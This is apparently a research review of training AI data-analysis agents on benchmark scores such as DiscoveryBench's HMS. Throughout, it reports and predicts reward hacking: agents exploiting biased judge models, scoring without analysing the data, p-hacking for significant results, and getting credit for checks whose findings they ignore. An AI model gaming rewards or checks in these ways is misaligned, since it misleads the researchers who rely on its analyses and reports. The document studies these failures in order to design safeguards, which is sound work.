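In the 2024 preprint of *DiscoveryBench*, Majumder and colleagues tested whether agents could use their true scores without any training. In this set-up, called Reflexion, the model wrote all its code at once and stated a hypothesis. It then received its HMS, wrote a reflection on how to improve, and tried the task again, with at most three attempts. The table compares the average HMS without and with this feedback.

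| Model | Real tasks | Synthetic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.5 → 24.5 | 14.1 → 15.7 |
| GPT-4 (preview) | 16.3 → 19.5 | 8.7 → 12.9 |
| Llama-3 70B | 12.1 → 22.5 | 10.9 → 23.2 |

These gains show that the agents benefited from feedback at test time, but not that their judgment improved. The experiment did not change the models, so they would start the next task no better than before. The score also reveals part of the answer, so an agent that reports a positive relationship and gets 0 can report a negative one next time without analysing the data any better.

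Extra attempts can raise the score even if the agent ignores the feedback. Suppose each attempt has an independent 15% chance of scoring 100 and otherwise scores 0. An agent allowed up to three attempts, stopping when it succeeds, would average 39. Real attempts at one task often fail for the same reason, so the benefit would be smaller, but retries alone could still explain GPT-4o's rise from 15.5 to 24.5. A fairer comparison would give another group of agents three attempts and tell them only when to stop. Testing judgment would then require giving the agents new tasks without showing them any scores.

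### Models trained on similar tasks

DiscoveryBench provides 25 real tasks for training, based on 14 hypotheses, and about 60% of its synthetic tasks, which Majumder and colleagues suggest using as supervised data. But nobody appears to have published a model trained on HMS or on BLADE's scores. *AutoSDT* (Li, Moussa and colleagues, 2025) describes both benchmarks as used only for evaluation. The closest evidence comes from models trained on comparable tasks and then tested on DiscoveryBench.

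Li and colleagues collected 5,404 coding tasks from public research code, leaving out repositories that the test benchmarks used. They trained models to imitate the solutions, without using a reward signal. The largest model's HMS rose from 6.9 to 8.1, a small gain given that its scores varied by about 0.7 points between repeated attempts.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL*, report a much larger gain from a method that includes a reward. They built 1,686 tasks, each with a dataset, a hypothesis and a hidden graph of the steps an analysis should complete, such as inspecting the data, fitting a model and checking its assumptions. A program accepts a step if the code does the right kind of analysis and its output provides the required evidence. In a task with ten steps, each step and the final submission are worth 1/11 of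 the reward apiece. The language model gets credit for particular steps because a single score at the end cannot show which ones were useful.

The researchers first trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, to imitate 5,620 verified demonstrations, and then applied the step reward. The model's HMS rose from 20.0 to 35.2, with GPT-5 Mini as the judge. In the same comparison, GPT-5 Mini itself scored 26.9, and a 14-billion-parameter model from *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025), trained on automatically generated questions and code, scored 25.5.

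This is encouraging evidence that training on analysis steps can help with new data. None of the training files matched a DiscoveryBench file, and HMS was not the reward, so the model could not have learned to exploit HMS directly. But Xu and colleagues do not show how much of the gain came from the reward, because they separated the stages only on another benchmark, DataSciBench. There, imitation raised the success rate from 32.4% to 46.8%, and the step reward raised it to 56.3%. With an ordinary GRPO reward for whole runs, the success rate reached 49.5%.

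The step reward also requires the final submission to agree with one reference analysis within hidden tolerances. A sound analysis that reaches a different conclusion can therefore fail, as it can on DiscoveryBench.

A model can also complete every step without using much judgment. In one run that Xu and colleagues print, the agent tests whether flu-like illness in one age group helps predict the total a week later. It checks the statistical model's errors for patterns and finds an autocorrelation of 0.961, which would normally suggest that the statistical model is missing something. The agent moves on without revising it, though it later tries three alternative methods and reports the same conclusion. It gets full credit for the check because the reward is for running it, whether or not the agent acts on the result. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that accepted progress is "still a proxy for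 scientific quality".

In *DSGym*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model on 2,000 synthetic examples that a judge model had screened. Its accuracy rose from 45.3% to 59.4% on QRData, a benchmark of statistical and causal questions, and from 2.9% to 33.1% on the hard tasks in DABStep, a benchmark of business data. They had generated the training examples from a sample of those two benchmarks, so the benchmarks are weaker tests of how well the model handles unfamiliar data.

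### What each score would teach

Because no published model seems to have trained on the benchmarks' own scores, their effects as rewards are mostly predictions from the scoring rules.

Training on **precision** would probably teach a model to make few, safe choices. Adding a decision raises a run's expected precision only if its chance of matching the reference set is higher than the run's current precision. If three of four decisions match, a fifth needs a better than 75% chance. A model might estimate that a control variable is almost certainly sound but has only a 60% chance of being on the experts' list. Training would teach it to leave that variable out.

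Agents already tend towards simple analyses without a precision reward. In prediction tasks, Nie and colleagues observed agents falling back on simple baselines, such as predicting the median, and stopping once they had a valid result. They call this simplicity bias. The reward could make it worse, though nobody has tested that.

Coverage is calculated for a group of runs. For example, if three runs together match four of ten reference decisions, their coverage is 0.40. GRPO learns from differences in reward between runs in the same group, so giving every run the group's coverage as its reward would provide no training signal. The trainer must therefore divide the credit among the runs.

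| Run | Decisions matched | Coverage lost without this run | Share if matching runs split the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0.12 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0.12 |
| C | 1, 2, 4 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Under the first rule, A and B get no credit because each duplicates the other, although the group would lose decision 3 if both were removed. Splitting the credit avoids this. Both rules encourage variety, but neither penalises unsound decisions, so a model could learn to submit dozens of transformations to raise the chance that some match. Combining coverage with precision, as F1 does, would limit this.

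Training on **HMS** would favour the published conclusion. If one of the two zeros in the earlier group of four runs came from crashed code and the other from a sound analysis with a different control variable, training would discourage both equally. It would also discourage the model from naming its control variables in the answer, because extra variables lower the score.

Partial credit for vague answers would also train models to be vague when they are more likely than not to get the details wrong. If the context and variables are correct, a vague relationship scores 50. An attempt at an exact one risks scoring 0, so it scores higher on average only when the model has more than a 50% chance of getting the details right.

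Some tasks would even reward a model for not analysing the data. *GenoMAS* (2025) includes a test on 20 public biology tasks from DiscoveryBench, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. A model that did no analysis and repeated information in the question averaged about 32 overall, with about 70 on the nine tasks where this approach worked and about 1.5 on the other eleven. Ten of the 20 tasks use data on freshwater fish that are in DiscoveryBench's training split. Nie and colleagues similarly found that DiscoveryBench scores fell by only 44.4% when they withheld the data. These studies show that models can score points without analysing the data. Training would probably make models do this more, since guessing is easier than analysis, but this is a prediction.

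A reward can be computed without a published conclusion. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) rewards surprise, measured by how much the data change a language model's belief in a hypothesis. It uses this reward to guide a search for new hypotheses, not to train the model. Training on this reward could encourage false positives, which are often surprising too.

**A judge model's approval** may depend on wording. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which judges had biases such as a preference for certain words or for answers that praised themselves. With some of the biases, but not all, the judge's score kept rising during training while a score without the bias stalled or fell. The tasks were following instructions and answering health questions, but the same problem is plausible in data analysis. A model trained on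 BLADE might learn to describe a variable as "the player's physical characteristics", which a lenient judge could match to several of the experts' variables.

Li and colleagues warn that judge models may not measure whether a program is correct, which could make their scores unusable for reinforcement learning. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) describes training with a judge program that recomputes every analysis the agent cites and checks that each decision follows the laboratory's rule. Persuasive wording can't change the result, but the method needs a rule that settles the acceptable choices in advance, and the soccer question has none.

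### Rewarding a search for significance

P-hacking means searching through analyses for a statistically significant result. Majumder and colleagues state in DiscoveryBench's documentation that they do not expect people to use the data to train models that can make it worse. Stating this doesn't prevent such training, and HMS could encourage p-hacking. If most gold hypotheses report a relationship, a model that keeps searching until it finds one will tend to score higher than one that stops at an inconclusive result. BLADE's scores ignore the conclusion, so they don't directly reward such a search, but they don't discourage it either.

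In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), agents that strongly selected for significant results reported a significant result in 97 of 99 simulated datasets. On new data with no effect, the programs they chose gave a significant result only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, close to the expected 5%. The false positives came from choosing the program after seeing its result, and rewarding sound individual decisions would not prevent that.

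Replaying the agent's search many times and correcting for its selection reduced the false positive rate to 5.1%, but that many replays would add a lot of compute to each training run. An option that takes less compute is to include datasets with no real effect, such as the soccer data with shuffled ratings, and reward the model for reporting that it found no effect. These tasks should look like the others, or the model may learn to recognise them.

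### Safeguards and their limits

Rewards reveal parts of the reference set even if the trainer hides the set itself. If two runs differ in one transformation and only one run gets credit for it, the model learns something about what the set contains. Over thousands of runs, it could learn much of what the experts accepted without learning their reasons. The final test therefore needs a separate reference set that is never used for rewards. Both benchmarks' answers are already public, so whoever builds that test would have to collect new ones.

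The test should also use new datasets, preferably from different sources. DiscoveryBench's real training and test tasks both include data from the US National Longitudinal Surveys, so a model could improve by learning how those surveys work. Xu and colleagues checked for shared files and source names, but this can't detect whether a model already knew the published findings. Even with unfamiliar data, a higher HMS after training on HMS might only show that the model had learned what the score rewards. Testing the model on BLADE, or having experts judge its complete analyses without knowing which model wrote them, would be more convincing.

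Removing tasks that models can solve without the data would reduce the reward for guessing. Nie and colleagues drop a task if at least three of five models answer it correctly without the files. But the remaining tasks will more often have unexpected answers, so a model trained on them could learn to guess answers that contradict common sense.

Experts can correct some of the remaining problems by reviewing high-scoring runs, which may reveal tricks that exploit the score, and unmatched decisions in otherwise strong runs, which may be sound. They could review only a small share, because with the settings Xu and colleagues used, each training batch contains 128 runs, and 100 batches would produce 12,800. If 5% of the high-scoring runs used a trick, a random sample of 60 of them would have a 95% chance of including at least one that did, but the reviewers would still have to recognise the trick.

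The reviews would have to continue throughout training because, in the experiments with biased judges, exploitation began at very different times and some of the affected models barely declined on general tests.
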